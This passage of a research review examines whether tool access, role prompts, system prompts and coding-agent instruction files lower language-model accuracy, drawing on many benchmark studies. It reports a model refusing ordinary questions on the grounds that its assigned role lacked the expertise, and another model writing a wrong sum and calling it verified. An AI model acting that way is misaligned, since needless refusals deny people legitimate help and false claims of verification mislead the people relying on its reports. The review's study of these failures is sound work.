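| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 | 112 | 68 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 | 81 | 61 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 | 90 | 79 |

On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B with the calculator set-up got 45% of the Problems it had previously solved wrong, and solved 32% of those it had previously missed. Because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones, it lost more correct answers than it gained. On HotpotQA, the losses and gains nearly balance for the two stronger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that arithmetic is more fragile because one bad step ruins everything after it, while a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or memory.

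### Is the protocol to blame?

The middle term compares a model that has no tool with a model whose tool is broken. A model that requests a sum and gets nothing back may do worse than one in a normal tool loop. If the broken tool itself lowers accuracy by *s* points, the experiment overstates the protocol's harm by *s* points. It also overstates the working tool's benefit by *s* points, because replacing the broken tool removes that loss. The two errors cancel in the total. The experiment therefore shows that Qwen3-4B lost 32.76 points between the second condition and the fourth, but not that the protocol caused a loss of 54 points and the calculator recovered 21.

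*s* is probably large. The prompt for the working calculator includes instructions to use it for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head". If the stub runs used the same instructions, a model that followed them could not do the arithmetic itself when the stub returned an empty result. The prompts also differ in the order of the output. The plain reasoning prompt puts step-by-step working before the answer, while the tool-use prompt puts the final answer before the explanation. Models generate text in order, so working that comes after the answer can't improve it. Even the total of −33.36 may therefore partly reflect a worse prompt.

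Another condition in the same study is also evidence against blaming the protocol itself. When the calculator returned the correct final answer regardless of the model's input, Qwen3-4B scored 89.20% and Qwen3-32B scored 93.40%, both slightly better than with plain reasoning. The models could evidently make a call, read the result and report it, but they had trouble deciding what to calculate and when to stop. With the working calculator, Qwen3-4B made only 1.41 calls per problem, and 58% of its failures involved too few successful calculations. For example, one problem asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. A model that calculates 48 ÷ 2 and reports 24 has used the calculator correctly but has not added April's 48 clips to reach the answer, 72.

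GPT-4.1 mini had a different weakness, losing accuracy even when the tool supplied the correct answer. It scored 82.24% in that condition, compared with 90.72% alone. In 93 of its 585 failures with the real calculator, the calculator's last result was correct but the model's final answer was wrong.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) independently tests the effect of an empty tool. Six open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3-30B, answered questions by free reasoning, with working tools, and with tools that always replied "no information". The questions about small networks of connected points were the closest to simple tasks, since five of the six models answered at least 90% of them correctly by reasoning alone. The empty tools lowered accuracy on these questions by 7 to 22 points. Working tools, which computed the answer directly,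 raised it for all six models, by 2 to 8 points.

In 17% to 68% of their runs on harder questions about financial tables, four models kept calling the empty tools until they ran out of permitted calls. This failure occurs only because the tools are empty, so measuring the protocol's effect with a stub condition would wrongly include it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model sometimes replied "insufficient information" after a search found nothing, even though it could have answered correctly from memory.

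Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used a control that avoids the stub. They printed the tool's result in the prompt, so the model didn't have to call the tool. Phi-4 then answered 98% of questions about molecules correctly, compared with 75% when it had to call the tool itself. For the other five models, the difference was 0 to 7 points. The accuracy lost by requiring a call came mostly from calls the models never made, since a model that did call the tool was right at least 97% of the time. However, few of these models could answer the molecule questions well alone, so the result is better evidence about the protocol than about simple tasks.

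The size of the GSM8K losses also depends heavily on the set-up. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE-Bench*, ran eight systems with and without tools on 500 GSM8K problems, chosen because Qwen3-4B had found them hardest in a screening run. They obtained these results:

| Model | No tool | Tools available | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.6% | 86.8% | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.0% | 85.0% | −7.0 |
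| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 87.4% | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.6% | 92.2% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 94.8% | 94.0% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 94.8% | +0.6 |

Qwen3-4B lost 2.8 points here and 39.8 on Zhang and colleagues' clean problems. Both tests used the same model and benchmark, so most of the larger loss must come from the particular prompts, tools and settings. The three GPT models' changes are too small to distinguish from chance on 500 problems. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these text experiments, and its result doesn't suggest that access to tools hurts it on school arithmetic.

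### Did the tool add anything?

Even if the size of the tax is uncertain, a calculator has little to offer a model that already gets the sums right. Zhang and colleagues express this through capability overlap. They take the items that a model answered correctly with the working tool and incorrectly with the stub, which they treat as items that benefited from the tool. The overlap is the share of those that the model also solved by plain reasoning:

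overlap = (benefited items also solved by plain reasoning) / (all benefited items)

On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B had 673 such items and solved 603 of them (89.6%) without a tool. The overlap was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the tool's apparent benefit duplicated what the model could already do.

The conclusion is plausible, but these percentages are weak evidence for it. If a model failed an item only because the stub misled it, that item counts as a benefit once the real calculator returns. Qwen3-4B also solved 85.4% of all items by plain reasoning, so a random selection of items would overlap by about 85%. The high GSM8K figures mostly reflect how easy the problems were for these models. The measure is more informative on HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1 mini solved 87% of all items alone but only 56% of the 57 that benefited, so the tools there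 seem to have supplied something it lacked.

The direct comparison in the table above is simpler and doesn't depend on the stub. The calculator helped Qwen3-4B on only 117 of 2,500 items, which it answered correctly with the tool but missed by plain reasoning.

### Sending the model back for another step

If models stop too early, a check at the moment of stopping might recover some correct answers. Zhang and colleagues built such a check, a small neural network called G-STEP. It runs when the model tries to give its final answer, and uses the state of the run so far, including the tool calls made and the wording of the model's reasoning. If the network estimates at least a 5% chance that continuing would help, the program prompts the model to check its evidence and make another tool call. Zhang and colleagues trained the network mainly on cases where the tool run had failed and plain reasoning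 had succeeded.

On held-out GSM8K problems, G-STEP raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.64% to 69.12%. A variant that also told the model to reason in words before its next calculator call reached 74.88%, closing about three-quarters of the gap to plain reasoning, which scored 82.64%. The best version closed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1 mini. On HotpotQA, where the gap was smaller, it added 1.8 points for Qwen3-4B and nothing for Qwen3-32B.

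The results for Qwen3-4B fit the view that early stopping and too little written reasoning caused much of its loss. For simple tasks, though, removing the calculator is an obvious alternative to G-STEP. The same model without a calculator scored higher in all three GSM8K tests, and it needs no extra network or calls.

### When the tool returns text

Unlike a calculator, which returns one number, a search tool returns passages that the model has to read and judge, and these can mislead it. In *Help or Hurdle?*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 4, on 25 existing datasets with 30 sets of tools, among them web search, Wikipedia and a programming forum. The tools were connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for linking models to outside services.

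Accuracy fell by an average of 9.5% in relative terms, where a fall from 80% to 72% would count as 10%. That figure averages the declines on three kinds of task: 1.4% for choosing how a description continues, 10.2% for reasoning and 17.0% for writing code. Individual results varied widely. On one set of short programming tasks, Qwen 2.5 fell from 79% to 38%, while GPT-4 rose from 78% to 80%.

On the easiest dataset for these models, they choose the right continuation of a how-to article. They scored between 91% and 99% without tools and lost 0 to 5 points with them. That is probably the study's best estimate of the loss on simple tasks, and it is much smaller than the loss on code.

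The experiment measures the effect of calling a tool rather than the effect of having tools available. The prompts told the models to use the tools, and the researchers analysed only runs in which a model did so. Without that instruction, a model might have skipped many of these calls. The selection could also distort the comparison if models were more likely to comply on harder questions, because the questions in the runs with tools would then be harder on average than those in the runs without.

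The increase in token use is clearer. Song and colleagues report that input grew by a factor of 3.25 to 236.5. Most of their figures are ratios of the new total to the old, but 3.25 is the increase divided by the old total, which makes the equivalent ratio 4.25. The 236.5 is for Claude 4 on the description tasks, where total input rose from about 0.04 million tokens to 9.46 million and average accuracy fell by 3.3%.

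The reason retrieved text lowers accuracy is less certain. Song and colleagues suggest that the text conflicts with what the model already knows. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* includes examples in its case analyses, such as a wrong identifier that came from a search, replaced a correct one and made every later calculation wrong. The same tools are very useful when the model lacks the fact. In tests by Li and colleagues, tools raised average accuracy by 26 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that most of the models could not answer from memory.

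### Agents that work with images

Models trained to use tools on images show little net loss in accuracy from using them. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu et al., 2026) tested two open systems, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write short programs to crop or enlarge an image or calculate something from it. The study compared each system's normal scores with its scores under a prompt that forbade code. Thyme's scores differed by no more than 1.5 points on 14 of 15 benchmarks. DeepEyesV2's scores differed more, but in both directions. Tools raised its score by 4.8 points on one set of chart questions and lowered it by 5.3 points on one set of mathematics problems.

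The net changes are small because gains and losses nearly cancel. Compared with the tool-free run, 9.3% of the items on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool went from wrong to right, and 9.4% went from right to wrong. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. Most of the problems these systems solved with tools did not require them. 93.2% of DeepEyesV2's successes and 96.0% of Thyme's were also solved without tools by the same system, a separately trained text-only reasoner, or both.

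Guo and colleagues also replaced the tool's results with an empty placeholder while leaving the model's request in place. Neither system lost more than 4.2 points on any benchmark, whereas Qwen3-4B lost 54 points with an empty calculator. Among other differences between the experiments, the models in Guo's test could still see the picture and were not told to avoid working out the answer themselves. An empty result seems to be most damaging when the prompt has told the model to depend on it.

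Training may be another reason that tools make little net difference to these systems' accuracy. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tracked how many answers a crop-and-zoom tool fixed and how many it broke over the course of reinforcement learning. The training mainly reduced the number of broken answers and did little to increase the number of fixed ones. Overall scores improved mostly because the models got better at the tasks without the tool.

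## Do system prompts and instruction files make models less accurate?

System prompts and instruction files sometimes make models less accurate, but the losses are usually small. Assigning a model a role ("You are a physics expert") tends to change accuracy little, although some roles lower it. Files that tell coding agents how to work on a particular project raise costs and have had no measurable effect on success. The clearest loss in a commercial product came from a two-sentence length limit that Anthropic added to its coding agent, Claude Code, in April 2026. Nearly all of these results come from tasks that the models often fail, so they are weaker evidence about simple tasks than the tool experiments are.

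### Role descriptions

Many system prompts open by giving the model a role. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 roles, from "mother" to "software engineer", on 2,410 MMLU questions. Some prompts assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others assigned it to the model's audience ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The control prompt contained only the question.

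All nine models were open, and the largest had about 70 billion parameters. None of the 162 roles raised accuracy significantly, and a few lowered it. More roles hurt Llama 3 70B than any other model, while none significantly affected Qwen 2.5 7B or 72B. Choosing the best role for each question would have raised accuracy, but Zheng and colleagues found no way to predict that role much better than by picking at random. Much of this gain is probably luck, because a model that gets 162 tries at a question with four options will often be right at least once.

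Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on commercial models in *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 198 doctoral-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, so any single run had little influence on the result.

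On the science questions, no expert role reliably improved any model, even when the expertise matched the subject. The only significant gain came when the prompt described Gemini 2.5 Flash as a young child who sometimes mixes things up. It scored 9.8 points higher, which the researchers attributed to a quirk of that model. On MMLU-Pro, no expert role significantly helped five of the six models, and nine comparisons were significantly worse than the baseline. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained from all five expert roles, including 8.9 points from the engineer role.

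The baseline already had a system prompt, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly," so the experiment measured the effect of adding a specific role to a general one. The questions were also hard, since people with doctorates in the relevant field get about 65% on GPQA Diamond.

Roles that imply ignorance lowered accuracy more. o4-mini scored lower as a layperson, a young child and a toddler, and GPT-4o scored lower as a toddler. As with the instruction to answer in riddles, whether this is a regression depends on what the developer wanted. A model that answers physics questions badly after being told it is four years old is arguably following the instruction. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) found that several other reasoning models kept reasoning at a level their assigned character shouldn't be capable of.

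When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. The same model lost 40 points on easy questions when Paturi and colleagues gave it a tool it didn't need. In both cases, it seems to have treated a description of its purpose as a limit on what it could answer. A travel agency that calls its assistant "an expert in travel" might therefore get some refusals on other subjects, at least from this model.

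### Studies that found larger effects

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found clearer harm on smaller models. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, they tested expert roles on six open models. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. One easy problem was to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but miscounted the outcomes and answered incorrectly when given the role of a mathematics expert.

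Hu and colleagues suggest that a role puts the model into a mode of following instructions that interferes with recalling facts. They didn't test this directly, but it fits their finding that MMLU losses were larger for models trained more heavily to follow system prompts. Llama was at the high end of their scale, and Zheng and colleagues had also found Llama 3 70B unusually prone to losing accuracy when given a role. The same sensitivity can be useful, as when a long "safety monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

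Details that have nothing to do with the task can also lower scores. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave nine open models an expert role, a name or a favourite colour and tested them on 27 tasks, including GSM8K. Expert roles did no significant harm on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Names and colours did worse, with drops of almost 30 points in the most extreme cases. Those figures overstate the typical effect because each is the worst result from twelve names or six colours, and the worst of several noisy scores tends to fall below the baseline even if the names and colours have no effect. A regression analysis of all the names and colours still found a significant average loss.

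Telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers, or having them answer first without the role and then revise, helped only the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. These remedies lowered the smaller models' performance.

The strongest evidence in favour of roles comes from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined an expert role with a request to think step by step, tested 20 small or older models on seven benchmarks, and reported gains of up to 44 points. The largest gain is almost certainly due to a scoring problem. On algebra questions with five options, Gemma 3 12B scored 67.32% with the role and 23.23% without it. The lower score is close to the 20% expected from random guessing, yet the same model solved about 85% of GSM8K problems without a role.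 The scoring program takes the first part of the response that fits the answer format, such as a capital letter from A to E, so a role that changes the layout of a response can change the score without changing the model's answer. The same doubt applies to the losses, including Phi-4's fall from 64.6% to 40.0% on a set of science questions.

GSM8K is the closest of these benchmarks to a simple task, and roles did very little there. Compared with a plain request to think step by step, the five OpenAI models changed by between −1.2 and +0.8 points:

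| Model | Step by step | With expert role | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.96% | 85.75% | −1.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.04% | 87.79% | +0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 86.73% | 86.66% | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 89.08% | 88.48% | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.02% | 88.78% | +0.76 |

Changes this small could easily be chance.

Instructions on how to do a task can help much more than assigning the model a role, at least when the model is struggling. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), relevant instructions raised Qwen3-4B's score from 22.9 to 37.5 on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Results for code are mixed. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) found that more detailed prompts made no significant difference to a model it calls GPT-20B, but in another comparison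 they multiplied the odds of correct Java code by two to five.

### Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent is a model with tools for reading, editing and running the files of a software project, or repository. More than 60,000 public repositories now contain a file written for such agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes the project's layout, conventions and test commands. The agent's harness loads this file at the start of a session, so it works much like an extra system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md since September 2026 in projects that have no CLAUDE.md.

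*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files help coding agents. The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The tasks were real bugs and feature requests, and an agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests. Of the 438 tasks, 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark whose repositories have no instruction files, so each agent generated its own with its maker's recommended command. The other 138 came from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written an instruction file. For these, the researchers compared results with no file, a generated file and the developers' file.

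| Tasks | Instruction file | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | generated | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| New tasks | generated | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| New tasks | developers' own | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, neither the small losses nor the small gain is significant. The agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038), so the content of a file seems to matter somewhat. The cost figures are averages over the four agents. With the developers' files, the cost per task rose by about 6% for GPT-5.1 mini but 42% for GPT-5.2.

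Costs rose because the agents followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched more files and used the tools that the instructions mentioned. For example, agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. GPT-5.2 also used, on average, 22% more reasoning tokens with generated files on SWE-bench Lite, 14% more with generated files on the new tasks and 20% more with the developers' files. The repository overviews in most files didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer to reach it, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context.

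An earlier experiment found savings instead. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small changes, each of at most 100 lines in five files, with and without the repository's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and median output tokens fell by 16.6%. They checked a sample of 50 tasks for aborted runs and trivial edits but didn't otherwise score correctness, so some of the time saved may have come from worse work.

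Whether a context file saves or wastes effort may depend on the instructions in it. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) gives an example from opshin, a compiler project whose file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished about 23% sooner. This comparison covers only a handful of tasks and isn't statistically significant, but it shows how an instruction could save more effort than it adds.

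Khatri's main experiment measured correctness. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three repositories, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each agent tried every task three times under three conditions: no instructions, the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, and notes that the agent could consult when it wanted. In two of the three repositories, the notes were 10 to 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md file, so that condition changed both the content and how the agent received it.

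| Instructions | Claude Code: passed | Codex: passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| Whole file in the prompt | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Notes to consult | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

The differences could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Khatri estimates by simulation that it would miss a true difference of 30 points more than 40% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. When an agent narrowly failed, the cause was usually an engineering mistake, such as wiring up a check incorrectly, rather than a missing fact that the file could have supplied.

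### What this means for simple tasks

A file that makes no overall difference on hard tasks could still do harm on easy ones, where there are few failures left to fix. For example, suppose a file makes an agent fail 4% of the tasks it would otherwise pass, and pass 4.9% of the tasks it would otherwise fail. These effects cancel out if the agent passes 55% of tasks without the file, but if it passes 98%, the file lowers its success rate by 3.8 points.

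Khatri's results give a little direct evidence against such a loss. On most tasks, an agent either passed every attempt under all three conditions or failed every attempt. The tasks an agent always passed without instructions were simple for that agent, and adding instructions rarely made it fail them. But there were only a few such tasks, with three attempts per condition, so a loss of a few points would not have shown up.

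Tasks that look simple to people can still be hard for agents. Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, had agents rebuild five "trivial" Python libraries from an instruction file alone, trying all 31 combinations of five kinds of instruction. Only 13% of the versions built by GPT-5.4 passed all the original tests, and none of those built by Gemma 4 did. Including every kind of instruction didn't reliably improve the code. Because the file was all the agents had to work from, the study had no condition without instructions for comparison.

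### Two sentences in Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | March 26 | April 10 |
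| A length limit in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 |

Only the length limit did harm by adding text. The change in effort altered a setting, and the bug removed text the model needed. The complaints began in early March, about six weeks before the limit was introduced, so they can't be used to measure the harm it did.

Anthropic wrote the limit for Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to produce longer answers than its predecessor. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final response, "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic shipped the limit with the new model. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a line-by-line ablation of the system prompt on a broader set of evaluations and found that the limit had lowered the score on one of them by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

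This is the most direct evidence that a short instruction can make a current product less accurate, but it is thin. Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or give its size, its difficulty or a margin of error, and it didn't say whether 3% means percentage points. Someone who tests many lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. The fact that two models showed the same drop makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also says that the harm came from the limit "in combination with other prompt changes". (The next section covers how instructions interfere with one another.)

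Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the word limit may have hurt performance by cutting useful reasoning along with unnecessary text. If so, simple tasks should have suffered less, since they need less reasoning. Anthropic published no results that would test this.

The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of removing individual lines. This instruction was written for one model but also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which should no longer happen. Changes that might make the model less capable also get a longer trial period and a gradual release.

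Three months later, Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, with no loss on its coding evaluations, according to the company's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Tariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, said in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that the newer models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. The unchanged score suggests that most of the old prompt had stopped helping on those evaluations, but it doesn't show that the text was doing harm.

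### Extra instructions on easy coding tasks

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested added instructions on 24 coding tasks that models nearly always solve, using Claude Sonnet 5 and six large open models. The experiment varied the wording of the user's request rather than the system prompt, and kept the goal and the tests the same.

One version of the request asked the model to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. On easy combinations of model and task, success fell from 98.8% with the plain request to 96.4% with the longer one, and the models made about three times as many changes outside the scope of the task. Across all tasks, success fell from 96.5% to 95.2%. In the matched comparisons where the results differed, the plain request did better 26 times and the longer one 13 times. A split at least that uneven would occur by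 chance about 5% of the time.

The loss on easy tasks may be overstated. Weinberger and Hozez also found an apparent gain of 4.8 points on hard tasks, which shrank to 0.4 when they used separate runs to decide which tasks were hard. If they originally chose both the easy and hard tasks from the runs that supplied the baseline, that selection likely produced some of the 2.4-point loss too. They don't report a corrected figure for easy tasks.

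Asking for several approaches multiplied the six open models' reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4. In a typical run, the model considered about three extra solutions and discarded them. Asking the model to be especially certain made it recheck facts it had already settled and rerun tests that had passed. In the most extreme loop, a model repeated a test suite that had already passed six times. Neither instruction improved the success rate.

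On well-specified tasks, an instruction that asked for the smallest sufficient change and told the model when to stop did not measurably raise costs or lower the success rate. But on one ambiguous task, it led models to skip the repository file that contained the actual requirements. Three of five runs failed hidden tests, compared with none of five under the plain request. This is a very small sample, but the failure resembles the one in Claude Code, where an instruction meant to save words also seems to have removed something the model needed.

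## What happens when instructions accumulate or conflict?

Adding instructions can cause three problems. A model with many instructions follows a smaller share of them. An instruction that looks harmless can make the model worse at the task itself. If two instructions contradict each other, the model has to break at least one. Only the second problem always reduces accuracy, since a model can ignore a rule about style and still answer correctly. On easy arithmetic, rules about output format have lowered most models' accuracy little or not at all, but losses on harder problems can be large.

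### Hundreds of instructions at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included a list of exact words. Each word counted as one instruction, and the list grew from 10 words to 500. A program then checked how many of the words appeared. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
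|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high effort) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 98.0% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

With long lists, models mostly left words out rather than using a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". In lists of 150 to 200 words, they were more likely to miss later words. In longer lists, errors were spread more evenly.

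The reports mostly stayed coherent, according to a model that graded them, except those from o3 and o4-mini, which were short. With 500 required words, o3 wrote about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. For most models, the extra instructions lowered compliance without clearly harming the main task.

Newer models can handle much longer lists. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems. The newer models missed none at 500 words, so Arize extended the lists into the thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000, while GPT-5.5 still included 99%.

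Some of the new failures had little to do with forgetting. Claude's safety filter blocked requests whose word lists included combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". When the list had more than 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on private reasoning and wrote little or no report. Xu and colleagues saw a similar failure in models that ran out of tokens when given 128 tools.

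### Following every rule

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on combinations of 1 to 12 rules drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. An answer passed only if it followed every rule. GPT-5.5 did best, but its pass rate fell below 50% at seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three rules or fewer.

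GPT-5.5 could include 99% of 5,000 words and still fail this test because the rules were harder and the scoring was stricter. On average, models followed even a single rule only about 71% of the time. A report with 99% of the words is also missing about 50, so it would fail a test that required all of them. Small failure rates compound across rules as they do across the steps of a scaffold. A model's chance of following every rule drops to about one half at 69 rules if it follows each one 99% of the time, and at seven rules if it follows each one 90% of the time.

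Vasileva also found little sign that pairs of rules interfere with each other. Breaking one rule was only weakly correlated with breaking another (0.07 on average, where 0 means no relation), and much of that correlation came from rules that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. The test excluded contradictory combinations, but for compatible rules, failures seem to come more from the number and difficulty of the rules than from particular pairings. Planning the answer first didn't help, and letting the model correct itself or make five attempts raised the limit by only one or two rules.

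Many rules in real system prompts apply only when a user does something specific. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested such rules, which they call guardrails, by adding them to the system prompt of a text-adventure game. Each guardrail told the model to output certain text under a certain condition, and the researchers sent messages that met those conditions. As the number of guardrails rose from 1 to 20, the pass rates of all five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, approached zero. The test contained no contradictory rules, attacks or long contexts. The real system prompts the researchers collected averaged 5.1 guardrails.

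These models date from early 2025 or before, and Arize's rerun doesn't show how much newer ones have improved on conditional rules. For a simple question, the harm may be minor. If the travel agency's assistant doesn't mention a tour when a customer asks for the capital of Australia, it has broken a rule, but its answer of "Canberra" is still correct.

### When a harmless rule breaks the answer

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding rules can make a model fail a task it has already solved. For each of 21 models, they kept the problems it answered correctly without extra rules. They then derived five rules from each correct answer, covering its length, keywords, style, method and structure. An answer with 20 sentences might yield the rule "Write at least 18 full sentences." They added these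 rules to the problem and ran the model again.

The model had already produced an answer that was correct and met the rules, so harmless rules should leave the score near 100%. These are the shares of solved problems that six of the models still got right:

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-step factual questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
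| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.3% | 73.9% | 78.1% |

In one GSM8K problem, three people have 40, 36 and 46 crabs, for a total of 122. Under rules that included the 18-sentence minimum, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out all three numbers correctly but then wrote "40 + 36 + 46 = 86" and described the total as verified. In a coding task, a rule required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash put it in the name of the main function, which the task had already fixed, so it failed even though its logic was correct.

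The scores overstate the harm from the rules. Because the test includes only problems the model had solved, it counts lost answers but not gained ones. Some of the original successes were presumably lucky, and any change to the prompt could undo them. Qi and colleagues checked this with six open models by rewording the mathematics problems to the same length as the versions with rules, without adding any rules. The models got 92.6% to 97.9% of the reworded problems right, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% with the rules. On average, rewording alone accounts for about half of the 10.6-point loss, which leaves about 5 points for the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such control, lost only 3.3 points on mathematics, so the rules may not have hurt it there.

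Checking only whether models follow the rules would miss a drop in their accuracy. When Qi and colleagues required up to 16 keywords in answers to mathematics problems, eight models included more than 94% of the keywords on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. Most of the loss came with the first five keywords. Telling models to put the correct solution first and the rules second didn't reliably help.

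Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code may have done similar harm, although it could also have removed useful reasoning. The loss was much larger in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), which combined formatting rules with GSM8K problems. One model's accuracy fell from 93% to 27%, according to Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Some of that drop could be a scoring error. The grader reads the last number in the response, so it marks a correct solution wrong if a rule leads the model to write another number after its answer.

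### Too much attention to the rules?

Qi and colleagues suggest that models fail because they pay too much attention to the rules. In a language model, attention is the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when the model produces the next one. At each step, the researchers found the smallest set of tokens that received half of the total attention. They then calculated

attention score = (rules' share of that set) / (rules' share of the whole context)

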